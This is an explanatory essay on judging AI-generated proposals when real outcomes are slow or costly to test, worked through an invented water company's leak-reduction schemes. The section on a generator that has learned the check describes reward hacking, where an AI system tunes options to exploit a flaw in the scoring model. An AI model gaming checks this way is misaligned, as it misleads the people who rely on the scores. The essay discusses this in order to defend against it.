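# Verifying AI-Generated Options When Outcomes Cannot Be Tested Cheaply

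## When checking an option costs more than producing it

AI systems can propose plans, designs, research results and business strategies in minutes, often hundreds at a time. Finding out whether a proposal works usually takes longer, sometimes much longer. Verification means judging a proposal before anyone relies on it. Some proposals are easy to verify, such as a finished sudoku, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. For others, the only conclusive test is to carry out the proposal, which may take years, cost millions or do irreparable damage. People choosing among such proposals must rely on weaker evidence. The methods for doing so come from computer science, statistics and economics, and from older trades such as drug testing and engineering.

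This example uses an invented water company and invented numbers. The company loses treated water through leaking pipes and asks an AI system for ways to cut the loss. The system proposes 200 schemes. Ten would work, but nobody at the company knows which. A working scheme is worth £20 million, and rolling out one that fails loses £10 million. An expert needs eight hours to review each scheme. A full trial of one scheme takes three years and costs £2 million.

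Each scheme is an *option*, which is a candidate answer, design, plan or decision that an AI system proposes. The *generator* is the system that produces options. The company cares about the *outcome*, which is what happens when it carries out a scheme. In a *full trial*, the company observes the outcome itself. A *check* is any procedure, human or machine, for judging an option before anyone knows its real outcome. The expert's eight-hour review and a run through a computer model of the pipes are both checks. Many checks rest on a *proxy*, an earlier or cheaper measurement that stands in for the outcome. For example, the company might measure a district's water flow at night, a month after the work, as a sign of the result over three years. So far the company chooses the scheme itself. Letting the AI system choose would be *delegation*.

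The *base rate* is the share of generated options that are in fact good, here 10 in 200, or 5%. A real company would have to estimate it from how earlier proposals turned out. If the company rolled out everything, the ten good schemes would earn £200 million and the other 190 would lose £1.9 billion. If it ran a full trial of everything, it would spend £400 million to find schemes worth £200 million. Even a trial of one scheme picked at random would lose money on average, because a 5% chance of £20 million is worth £1 million and the trial costs £2 million.

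A trial is worth its cost once a scheme has more than a 10% chance of working. Rolling the scheme out untested breaks even at a one-in-three chance, and is better than running the trial first only above 80%. These calculations leave out the three-year wait and assume that a trial always gives the right answer. Still, they suggest that the company needs a check that is far cheaper than a trial and good enough to raise some schemes' estimated chance of working from 5% to well over 10%.

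Experts might be able to verify the schemes, but one person working full time would need 40 weeks, or 1,600 hours, to review all 200. *Review capacity* is the number of options that qualified people can examine properly in a given time. For this reviewer, it is five schemes a week.

Reviewers also make two kinds of mistakes. The *false-pass rate* is the share of bad options that a check passes, and the *false-rejection rate* is the share of good options that it rejects. An expert who passed 19 of the 190 bad schemes and rejected two of the ten good ones would have a false-pass rate of 10% and a false-rejection rate of 20%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models that check one another's answers, uses the statistical terms false positive rate and false negative rate, respectively.

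Checks tend to err in one direction, either rejecting good options or accepting bad ones. *Veritas* (2026) describes software that writes automatic checks for AI agents' tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the generated checks erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the benchmark's official checks more often accepted wrong ones. A second check helps with either error only if it fails on different options. If two computer models of the company's network both take the age of the pipes from the same faulty map, they will agree and both be wrong. Mistakes that several checks or pieces of evidence share are called *correlated errors*, and they make agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

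### Easy, even and hard to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei sorts tasks by how the effort of checking an answer compares with the effort of finding one. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates against the constraints, whereas checking a finished grid takes only one reading of each row, column and box. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* describes factoring, a more extreme case. Nobody can in practice recover two 1,000-digit primes from their product, but a computer can confirm a proposed pair in a split second.

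Some answers take about as much work to check as to produce. The obvious way to check the sum of two 900-digit numbers, for example, is to add them again. Wei puts some data-processing programs in the same class, since following another person's code can take as long as writing it. Factual questions seem to belong there too. When Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, checking improved results more on sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on questions of knowledge. Their explanation is that confirming a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as stating it. They also count matrix multiplication as a case with no shortcut, which is true for a model that rereads the working. Freivalds' algorithm does provide a shortcut, by multiplying both sides by a random vector and comparing the results.

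Some solutions take longer to check than to propose. Wei's example is a new diet. Anyone can write "Eat only bison and broccoli" in a few seconds, but it would take years to learn whether the diet does a general population any good. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) points out that writing software may be fairly easy, while showing that it has no vulnerabilities can require a full security audit. Part of the difficulty is that one example is enough to prove a vulnerability exists, but a search that finds none may not have been thorough enough.

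Like the diet, the leakage schemes take more work to check than to produce. Researchers disagree about whether checking is generally easier than producing, but the company's problem doesn't depend on that, because its own case is clear enough.

A task can move between these classes if somebody prepares for it. A competition problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, and a good set of test cases lets a reviewer run code quickly instead of reading through it. The generator can do some of the preparation too. Programs that solve certain optimisation problems can output a certificate along with the answer, which is a short piece of evidence that no better answer exists. A phone can then confirm an answer that took a large computer hours to find. The water company can't get such a certificate, but it could build one model of its network, run all 200 schemes through it, and require every scheme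 to come with a prediction, such as the night flow in a named district after one month.

Preparation of this kind only makes checking faster. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on training language models, warns that an automatic, perfectly repeatable check can still measure something other than the goal, and that a model in training will then learn to satisfy the check. The handbook rates the gap between check and goal as small for matching the final answer to a mathematics problem and large for scoring how a model searches the web. Likewise, a good result in the network model does not prove that a scheme will work in the real network.

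### Verifier's law

The cost of checking matters a second time, earlier on, when developers train the generator. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to check and therefore easy to train on:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking a given solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
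4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse.

Wei claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to the extent to which the task has these properties, and calls this verifier's law. Wei also makes the stronger claim that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

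The reasoning relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a check scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A fast check that can run in parallel produces more scored attempts. When people agree on the right answer and the scores have little noise, each score moves the model in the right direction. A continuous score distinguishes near misses from attempts that are far off, so the model can learn even when every attempt falls short.

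A thousand machines running a one-second check can score about 86 million attempts a day, while the water company would get 200 scores in three years if it ran all its trials at once.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes candidate solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One task it was given was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons. Anyone can measure the result instantly and exactly, and a smaller hexagon is better, so the problem has all five properties.

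The history of AI benchmarks, which Wei cites as evidence for the law, supports it less than it seems to. Most of these benchmarks were easy to verify, and AI has since solved most of them. But Wei also remarks that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few tasks that could have counted against the law.

A better test comes from Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*. They counted 55 cases in 22 domains in which an AI system improves itself in a loop of attempts and checks, and they placed each domain on a ladder of five rungs according to how people verify its practical work:

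| Rung | How people verify the work |
|---|---|
| 1 | executable tests or an exact match with a known answer |
| 2 | simulation |
| 3 | reproducing a reported result |
| 4 | carrying out a protocol with a physical instrument |
| 5 | an expert's marking scheme, with no ground truth |

Of the 55 loops, 53 were in domains on the bottom three rungs. Loops might instead appear wherever models are already good, so the researchers tested this explanation on the 17 domains with a capability score. Higher rungs were still strongly correlated with fewer loops after controlling for capability (−0.67), while the correlation between capability and loops fell to 0.45 after controlling for rung, which could be due to chance. Models score well on exam questions in economics, clinical decision support, law, history and philosophy, which are all on rung 5, but the census found only one loop in these five domains,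 a narrow one that classifies criminal charges.

The census counts where researchers have built improvement loops, and they build them where it is easy to do so. It therefore supports the law's mechanism (practice accumulates where checking is easy) more directly than the law's prediction about how good AI becomes. That prediction seems likely to be right in direction, but nobody has shown that the relationship is proportional.

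Nobody can score millions of leakage schemes, so any skill the generator has at designing them must have carried over from training on other things. The water company is therefore likely to get weaker options where it is least able to spot them, and the fluent justification attached to each scheme doesn't show whether the scheme is weak.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model on the same asymmetry. In their model the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and on how long feedback takes. They divide work into four zones:

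| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | safe industrial zone | runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | human artisan zone | pure tacit zone |

The leakage schemes belong in the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms there will find it in their own interest to deploy without verifying. Their argument is theoretical, and the widening gap they forecast follows from their assumptions about the two costs. But their point about incentives is easy to reproduce with the company's invented numbers. An unchecked rollout loses £8.5 million on average, so the company has no financial reason to order one. If customers or taxpayers bore the £10 million loss from each failure, the same rollout would earn the company £1 million on average.

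### Four reasons why nobody can test an outcome in time

"We can't test it" covers four different situations, and they need different remedies.

*Delay* means that the outcome arrives after the decision. Spending more money does not remove it, because the company would still wait three years even if it ran all 200 trials at once.

*Cost* is the problem when a test would give an answer in time but would cost more than the answer is worth, as with the £2 million trial of a scheme that has a 5% chance of working. More money does solve this problem, and so does anything that raises the scheme's chance of working before the trial begins.

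Testing an option could itself cause *irreversible harm*. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a very advanced AI system, which nobody can safely put where it could cause serious harm to see whether it does. In most fields people correct their mistakes by trying, failing and revising, but that works only if someone is still able to revise after the failure.

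*No agreed measure of success* means that people would still disagree about whether the option had worked even once its results were known. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that if people disagree about which answers are right, no check that always gives the same verdict on the same answer can be perfectly accurate. Two people want opposite verdicts on one answer, and the check can give only one. A longer trial or a faster computer would not resolve the disagreement.

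Bowkis and colleagues call tasks with clear criteria "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, almost everyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, though few people could define exactly what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are *hard-to-supervise tasks*, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all share the flaw. Researchers hope to address this with *scalable oversight*, which uses AI help to let people judge work they could not judge unaided, for instance by breaking it into pieces they can judge.

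### Sorting an option

The four reasons turn into four questions, and their order matters. The first is whether there is a measure of the outcome, because without one nobody can interpret the result of a trial. The second is whether the trial would cause unacceptable harm, because more time or money would not make such a trial acceptable.

1. Could a stranger, given the facts afterwards, say whether the option had worked? If not, the people with a stake in it should write down what would count as success before they look at any options. Where they cannot settle on one measure, they need several reviewers with different backgrounds, and a record of where those reviewers disagree.
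2. What is the worst that a trial could do, and could anyone undo it? If not, use checks that stop short of carrying the option out: analysis, simulation, tests in a contained setting. After those come small steps that someone can reverse, with a rule for stopping fixed in advance.
3. Will the outcome be visible before the decision is due? If not, look for a proxy that moves earlier and that has tracked the outcome in past cases.
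4. Does a full trial cost more than its answer is worth? If so, put every option through a cheap screen and save the trials for the few that come out well.

An option needs the check for each of these problems that it raises, and an option that raises none should go straight to trial.

The water company's schemes pass the first question because their results can be measured as a volume of water. Most also pass the second. A new way of scheduling repairs does no lasting harm if it fails, but a scheme that raises the pressure in old mains could burst them. The company should set aside any scheme with that kind of risk and test it in a model, then in one isolated district. The other schemes are both slow and expensive to test, so the company should run an inexpensive screen of all 200, take an early measurement on those that survive, and run full trials on a handful.

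On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to referee by reading, but it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent checking programs accept the proof. Sutherland (2026) timed two of those programs in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann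 Hypothesis*. One took just over three minutes on 64 processor threads, and the other took about 28 minutes on 80.

Even here, people had to check that the formal statement expressed the intended theorem. If it had been subtly wrong, the 17 million valid lines would have proved something else, so experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The fast check also settled only whether the theorem is true. Judging whether a new idea in mathematics is fruitful takes much longer. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Grant Sanderson of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown discussed how testing a conceptual breakthrough can take a century.

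A drug candidate's success can be measured, at least where the aim is survival or the end of an infection. But the drug may injure the people who take it, its benefits may take years to appear, and clinical trials are expensive. In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Cory-Wright lists such trials among the checks that cannot easily scale up as fast as AI generates ideas. Medicine's usual sequence of tests addresses these problems in about the right order. Laboratory and animal tests come first, then a few volunteers take small doses under observation, and only candidates that pass these stages reach a large trial. That trial often uses an early measurement, such as blood pressure, instead of waiting to count the heart attacks that the drug is meant to prevent.

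A corporate merger is especially hard to test. Shareholders may judge it by the share price, managers by costs saved, staff by jobs and regulators by its effect on competition, so they may disagree about whether it succeeded. The results take years to appear, and separating the firms after they have combined their staff and computer systems is slow and never fully restores what was there. The only full trial is the merger itself, which happens once, with no unmerged copy of the two companies for comparison. The board therefore has to choose its measure of success before it sees the AI system's list of targets. It can then check what it can of each proposal, such as whether the target's accounts are accurate, whether its largest customers can leave when the owner changes and how similar mergers turned out, though a bad merger can pass all of these checks.

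## How many options to generate, and how far to trust the best one

Suppose the water company screens all 200 schemes with its computer model of the network before an expert reads any of them. The expert will still spend some time on bad schemes that passed, and how much depends on the base rate *p*, the screen's false-pass rate *f* and its false-rejection rate *r*.

A generated option has a chance *p*(1 − *r*) of being good and passing, and a chance (1 − *p*)*f* of being bad and passing. Dividing the total by the good part gives the number of options a person must review for each good one kept:

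reviews per good option = 1 + (1 − *p*)*f* / (*p*(1 − *r*))

The 1 is the good option itself, and the fraction is the number of bad ones that come with it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to AI-written solutions to research problems, where experts have to read every solution that passes an automatic check.

The table applies it to the invented company, with a screen that wrongly rejects 10% of good schemes.

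| Schemes generated | Base rate | False-pass rate | Schemes that pass | Good ones among them | Reviews per good scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 20% | 47 | 9 | 5.2 |
| 200 | 5% | 5% | 18.5 (on average) | 9 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 20% | 414 | 18 | 23 |

At five reviews a week, the expert needs a little over nine weeks to review the 47 schemes in the first row and 83 weeks to review the 414 in the last. The extra 1,800 schemes yield nine more good ones but require 367 more reviews, or about 41 per additional good scheme. The larger batch's average of 23 reviews per good scheme therefore understates the work needed to find each additional one.

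The reciprocal of the reviews-per-good-scheme figure is the chance that a scheme that passed is good, which is 19% in the first row, 49% in the second and 4% in the third. A full trial is worth running when that chance is above 10%, or equivalently when there are fewer than ten reviews per good scheme. A pass alone would therefore justify a trial with 200 schemes but not with 2,000, even though the screen is the same.

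Cutting *f* saves far more work than cutting *r*. Halving the false-pass rate from 20% to 10% lowers the first row's figure from 5.2 to 3.1, while halving the false-rejection rate lowers it only to 5.0. But a false rejection costs the company £20 million, while a false pass takes eight hours of an expert's time if the expert catches it. Nie and colleagues therefore recommend setting a ceiling on false rejections first, then choosing the check with the fewest false passes. They also warn against judging a check by its accuracy when good options are rare. In this example, a screen that rejected all 200 schemes would be 95% accurate despite missing every good one.

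### More options, fewer good ones among them

The base rate in the last row falls because a generator tends to produce its most probable good ideas early, then repeats them or turns to less promising ones. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models an AI system that generates candidates, checks them, keeps the ones that pass and learns from what it kept. The key quantity is the chance that the next candidate is both good and new, which shrinks as the system uses up the easy finds.

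Avestimehr and colleagues derive the highest false-pass rate that keeps bad options below a chosen share of the new ones accepted. For a share of one half, the limit is (1 − *r*)*p*/(1 − *p*), where the base rate *p* counts only good options that are new. For the water company, the limit is 4.7% at a base rate of 5%, and 0.9% at a base rate of 1%. New good options become rarer as the search goes on, so a fixed check becomes too lax. They call this the contamination trap.

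They also prove how the number of candidates needed to find *D* different good options grows when some turn up much more often than others. If the *j*-th most common good option appears with a frequency proportional to *j*^−α, for some α above 1, the number of candidates needed grows as *D*^α. With α = 2, finding ten times as many good options takes a hundred times as many candidates. In the water company's invented figures, ten times as many schemes yield only twice as many good ones, which corresponds to an α of about 3.3.

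The proof depends on that particular pattern of frequencies and on the generator continuing to produce good options, old or new, at a steady rate. Nobody has shown that business plans or engineering designs meet these conditions, but a person can look for the pattern by counting the new good options in each successive batch. The cost covers only generation, so paying for checks would add to it.

Estimating the base rate requires an accurate count of successes, which is hard to get. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, describes a project that used AI and then human experts to screen 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. The project classed 13 as addressed, but eight of those solutions had already been published and only five seemed to be new. The survey adds that nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 were open, so 13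 in 700 isn't a success rate. If a company counted rediscovered schemes as new in the same proportion, it would overestimate its base rate 2.6-fold and plan for far too few reviews.

### When one good option is enough

Sometimes a person needs only one option and will take any that passes. Researchers on language models call this repeated sampling: ask the model the same question many times and submit an answer that a check accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how often it works. Let *s* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*, the chance that any one option passes. If a person generates *N* options and picks at random from those that pass, the chance of ending up with a good one is

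[*p*(1 − *r*)/*s*] × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*]

The first bracket is the share of passing options that are good. It is the reciprocal of the number in the review-cost formula, and generating more options doesn't improve it. The second bracket is the chance that at least one option passes, which quickly approaches 1 as the number of options grows. For the water company's first screen, the share is 19.1%. Ten schemes give a 17.8% chance of picking a good one and twenty give 19.1%, so the other 180 would add almost nothing. Only a better check or a better generator can raise that limit.

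Real models hit this kind of limit. The small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct got at least one right answer on 98% of the competition math problems in the MATH dataset when it had up to 10,000 attempts at each. Its most common answer was right only about 43% of the time. The model is old, but the same arithmetic applies to other models.

Extra attempts also help less than a model's average success rate suggests. The same model solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time, but Iyengar finds that the true figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A second model mostly fails on the same problems, so adding one helps less than it would if the two failed independently. Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B would have produced a predicted gain of five percentage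 points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

An option that passes only after many failed attempts should be trusted less than one that passes early. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that the expected share of false passes rises with the number of attempts needed to get a pass. Suppose a check wrongly passes 1% of bad options. If about one attempt in ten passes, roughly 9% of the passes are false, and if only one in fifty passes, about half are. When human experts re-marked accepted answers to mathematics problems, they found that the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts. Language models doing the same job underestimated that share.

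In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same effect in code. Easy tasks are solved in a few attempts, so the tasks left after many attempts are the hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false. When they penalized each false pass, such as a program with a subtle bug, further attempts soon stopped helping and then made the results worse.

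### Why the best score is probably too high

If the check gives scores, the company doesn't have to pick at random. It could rank its schemes by how much water the computer model predicts each would save, and take the top one. That scheme is probably a good choice, but it will probably save less water than predicted.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to fall short of that estimate, even when the estimates are right on average. Each estimate is a true value plus an error. An option can rank first because it is good or because an error raised its estimate, and usually both contribute.

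The effect is easiest to see when all the options are equally good, because then only luck separates them. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the winner of 10 options appears better than average by about 1.5, the winner of 100 by about 2.5, and the winner of 1,000 by about 3.2. The overstatement keeps growing with the number of options, *n*, but more and more slowly, roughly as the square root of 2 ln *n*.

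Real differences between the options reduce the optimizer's curse, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values were one standard deviation of error apart, they originally put the winner's expected shortfall at 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54, citing an error in the simulation. In that example, people pick the truly best option 73% of the time, so the choice is usually right even though the estimate is well off. The shortfall drops to 0.07 only when the options are three standard deviations apart.

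The remedy is to pull every score towards the average:

adjusted score = average + *k* × (score − average)

Here *k* is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. It is 1 when the scores contain no error, so the scores stay as they are, and 0 when the options are all equally good, so every score is replaced by the average.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the water company's schemes would actually save 2 million litres a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1 million. The computer model's errors also have a standard deviation of 1 million, so *k* is a half. A scheme counts as working if it saves more than about 3.6 million litres a day, which 5% do. The top score among 200 schemes will average about 5.9 million, which the adjustment lowers to 3.9 million.

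The adjustment changes the decision. Someone who accepted the estimate of 5.9 million and allowed only for the model's usual error would put the chance that the scheme works at 99% and roll it out at once. After the adjustment, the chance is about 66%, which is below the 80% at which an untested rollout becomes better than a trial, so the company should run the trial first.

Generating more schemes still helps here, but slowly. Going from 200 schemes to 2,000 with the same spread of quality would raise the winner's expected true saving by about half a million litres a day, and the overstatement by the same amount.

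Shrinking the scores can reverse their ranking when some are noisier than others, but not when all are equally noisy. Suppose one scheme scores 5 million in a rough calculation whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 million, and another scores 4.5 million in a careful one whose errors have a standard deviation of half a million. The first score shrinks to 2.6 million and the second to 4.0 million. This matters for AI-generated options because the boldest are often the ones the check has the least basis for scoring.

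The company can estimate *k* by plotting what each past scheme saved against what the model had predicted and taking the slope of the line. Without such a record, it must estimate the errors some other way and make an assumption about how true values vary. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), an essay on Smith and Winkler's method, notes that shrinking removes the bias only if that assumption is right. For instance, if most schemes are worthless and a few are superb, the formula above will mark down the superb ones too much.

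### When the generator has learned the check

Shrinking also assumes that the errors in the scores are unrelated to how the generator found the options. That assumption fails if the AI system can run the company's computer model and submits only the designs that scored best after thousands of runs. Suppose the faulty map lists a district of century-old pipes as new. The search will favour schemes that rely on that district, because the model underestimates their cost. The submitted schemes will then share the same error, and their average score will be too high as well, so pulling the scores towards that average doesn't fix them. Using a value of *k* taken from past schemes doesn't fix them either, because no one tuned those schemes against the model.

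Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that picking the highest score from a large enough batch can produce a similar failure, even without any intent on the generator's part. The paper compares the highest-scoring good option with the highest-scoring bad one. In a small batch, the top score tends to come from the group with the higher average, but in a very large batch it comes from the group whose scores are more spread out, because that group produces more extreme values.

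So if good options score higher on average but bad ones vary more, choosing the top score works better and better up to a point and then gets worse. For normally distributed scores, Yano and colleagues put the turning point at about

*n*\* = exp[(difference in average scores)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the turning point is about 7 options. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is nearly 3,000. Someone who knows these differences only roughly can learn little more from the formula than that a turning point exists. The formula also leaves out the base rate. When good options are rare, more of the generated options are bad, so the turning point comes at a smaller number of options.

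Yano and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the turning point without knowing which options are good. They fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores, treat the one with the higher average as the good options, and stop generating when the formula indicates that more would do harm. But if a generator has learned to score well on the check without producing good options, the higher curve could be the bad options, and the method would then give the wrong stopping point.

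*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that, in practice, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as a model produced more answers for a scoring model to choose from. The paper's remedy was to lower the scores of unusual answers. A second model is trained to predict the scoring model's internal features on typical answers. When it predicts them poorly, the answer is probably unlike any that the scoring model can score reliably. The water company could similarly mark down schemes unlike any that engineers have used to test the network model. However, this would also mark down some original schemes, which may be what the company wanted from an AI system.

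A check can get worse without any tuning if the generator improves, because better models make subtler mistakes. Iyengar compared 17 models on programming problems, using the original tests as the check and a much more thorough set of tests as the truth. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by the far stronger GPT-4o. For checks that give scores, Iyengar removed the effect by raising the pass mark for the stronger model, but a pass/fail test has no pass mark to raise. The company should therefore measure *f* and *r* again whenever it changes its AI system.

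The most practical defence against overoptimisation is a second check that the generator has never had access to. If the leading schemes do much worse on it than on the first check, they were overoptimised for the first. The company has to keep the second check from the generator afterwards too, because feeding the results back would make it another target.

### Splitting effort between producing and checking

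With a fixed budget, a person can generate more options or check fewer of them better. NOVA gives a formula for the case in which every option is checked. The number of options is the budget divided by the cost of producing and checking one, and multiplying that number by *p*(1 − *r*) gives the number of good options found. If producing a scheme costs the water company £1 and reviewing it costs £800, making generation free would let the same budget cover only about 0.1% more schemes, because nearly all the money goes on review.

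Most people would check only the most promising options. Avestimehr and colleagues show that no single split of effort between generating and checking is best for this approach, because the right split depends on how well the ranking separates good options from bad. They also give a formula for how much effort to put into each check. That effort rises as good options become rarer, but they derive the formula for checks that take much less effort than generation, whereas the water company's checks take much more.

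Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study a search in which every option gets a cheap score and a few get an expensive, conclusive check. The search ends when one option passes the check. They first work out the best policy for someone who knows how scores relate to success. Under this policy, the searcher runs the check if the option's chance of passing is above a single threshold, which is the cost of the check divided by the expected cost of the whole search.

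Suppose that generating and screening a scheme takes the water company six minutes of staff time and that the expert's review is always right. Finding one good scheme takes about 22 screenings and 5.2 eight-hour reviews, or 44 hours in total. A scheme is therefore worth reviewing if its chance of being good is above 18% (8 hours divided by 44). Schemes that pass the screen have a 19% chance, just above that threshold. Without the screen, finding one good scheme would take about 160 hours.

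In practice nobody knows the chances in advance. Dughmi and colleagues' method, ADAP, works in rounds with growing budgets:

1. Generate a batch of options, score them, and add them to the pool of options that nobody has checked yet.
2. Rank the whole pool and pay to check the highest-scoring ones, up to a limit for that round.
3. Stop if one passes. Otherwise start a new round with roughly twice the budget.

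Hard problems go through more rounds and so get more generation and checking than easy ones, which end early. Options that narrowly fail a check in one round stay available for the next.

Dughmi and colleagues prove that ADAP costs at most 154 times as much on average as the best policy with full knowledge, provided that a higher score never means a lower chance of success. That bound is too large to help with budgeting, but ADAP did much better in tests on contest mathematics and programming problems, where a check cost ten times as much as generating and scoring an answer. Among policies with fixed numbers of answers and checks, the cheapest that solved every problem cost 2.9 times as much as ADAP in mathematics and 5.5 times as much in programming. With the same budget as ADAP, a fixed policy succeeded in 74% of mathematics trials and 88% of programming trials, while ADAP succeeded in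 all of them.

Those tests included only problems for which the model had produced at least one right answer, which in mathematics meant 27 of 60. ADAP has no rule for giving up, so it would have kept going on the other 33. ADAP also depends on the scores ranking options correctly. Dughmi and colleagues prove that without some such assumption, any method can end up costing many times more than necessary, and the penalty grows with the cost of the expensive check. If an AI system has learned to game the scores, the assumption fails and ADAP would send the expert the most misleading options first.

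Iyengar's SPLIT method uses a small pilot on problems with known answers to estimate how often the generator succeeds and how often the check errs, then calculates the best use of the budget. Across tests in mathematics, science and programming, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best allocation in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one test.

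A strict check makes sense only when enough options are left after it, so a fixed rule does not work for every number of attempts. When an AI agent had a single attempt at repairing a software fault, checking its work lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the check rejected some correct repairs and there was nothing to replace them. SPLIT used no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

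Repeated checks are also worthwhile only in some cases. According to the review-cost formula, a second opinion helps if it lowers *f* by a larger percentage than it lowers 1 − *r*. On a set of difficult science questions, using the majority of nine language-model verdicts instead of a single verdict cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised the acceptance of right ones. On mathematics problems, it raised the acceptance of wrong answers more than that of right ones, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judge models.

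SPLIT's weakness for a company like this one is that its pilot needs options with known outcomes from the same generator that will produce the rest. The water company's finished schemes came from its own engineers and may be very different from the AI system's.

### When to stop generating

These rules follow from the results above, with the water company's invented numbers as the example.

1. Work backwards from review capacity. If the decision is due in ten weeks, the expert can read 50 schemes. The screen passes 23.5% of what it sees, so about 210 schemes will fill the expert's time. More are useful only if the company can rank them well enough to send the expert a better 50.
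2. Judge each batch by itself. Once the latest batch needs more than ten reviews per good scheme, passing the screen no longer justifies a trial. The extra 1,800 schemes, at 41, are far past that point, though an average over everything generated would partly hide it.
3. If one option is enough and the check only passes or fails, stop at the first pass. Another pass is no more likely to be good. Iyengar found that stopping there gave about the same success rate for 5% to 25% less spending. If the first pass comes only after dozens of failures, get an independent check before relying on it.
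4. If the choice goes to the highest score, test the leader after each batch on the check that the generator has never seen. Stop when the leader's score on the first check keeps rising and its result on the second does not.
5. Decide in advance when to give up. At the company's assumed rates, each scheme has a 4.5% chance of being good and passing the screen. If 65 schemes go by and the expert confirms none, that had only about a 5% chance of happening, so the assumed base rate is probably too high. The company should then change the request, the generator or the check before it asks for more.

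## Getting early evidence about a slow outcome

A leakage scheme that passes the hypothetical water company's screen has a 19% chance of working. That is enough to justify a full trial, but the trial takes three years. The company can get earlier evidence in five ways, each of which depends on an assumption that may be false.

| Method | What it assumes | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Test on past cases | New options resemble old ones, and the AI system did not already know the results | Accuracy drops on cases that finished after the system's training |
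| Simulation | The model includes everything that drives the outcome | Predictions miss new measurements, or the verdict changes when uncertain inputs change |
| Proxy | The option affects the outcome only through what the proxy measures | Outcomes differ between cases with the same proxy reading, depending on whether they had the option |
| Pilot | The test site and its staff are like the rest | The benefit shrinks at the next site |
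| Staged rollout | Harm appears before the next stage begins, and someone can undo it | Losses continue after the company stops |

### Past cases and simulation

The company can test a check on schemes it has already finished. It hides their results, runs the check on the original designs and compares the check's verdicts with the water actually saved. This takes days and gives an estimate of the check's false-pass and false-rejection rates.

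The estimate is often rough. If the company has records of 20 failed schemes and the check passes four of them, the estimated false-pass rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. The records also cover only schemes that someone chose to carry out. If engineers already threw out the hopeless ones, the company learns nothing about how the check handles them, and an AI system may propose many.

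If the check is a language model, its training data may also include the results of the old schemes, so it could reproduce them without having predicted them. The company should therefore give most weight to schemes whose results came out after the model's training data ends.

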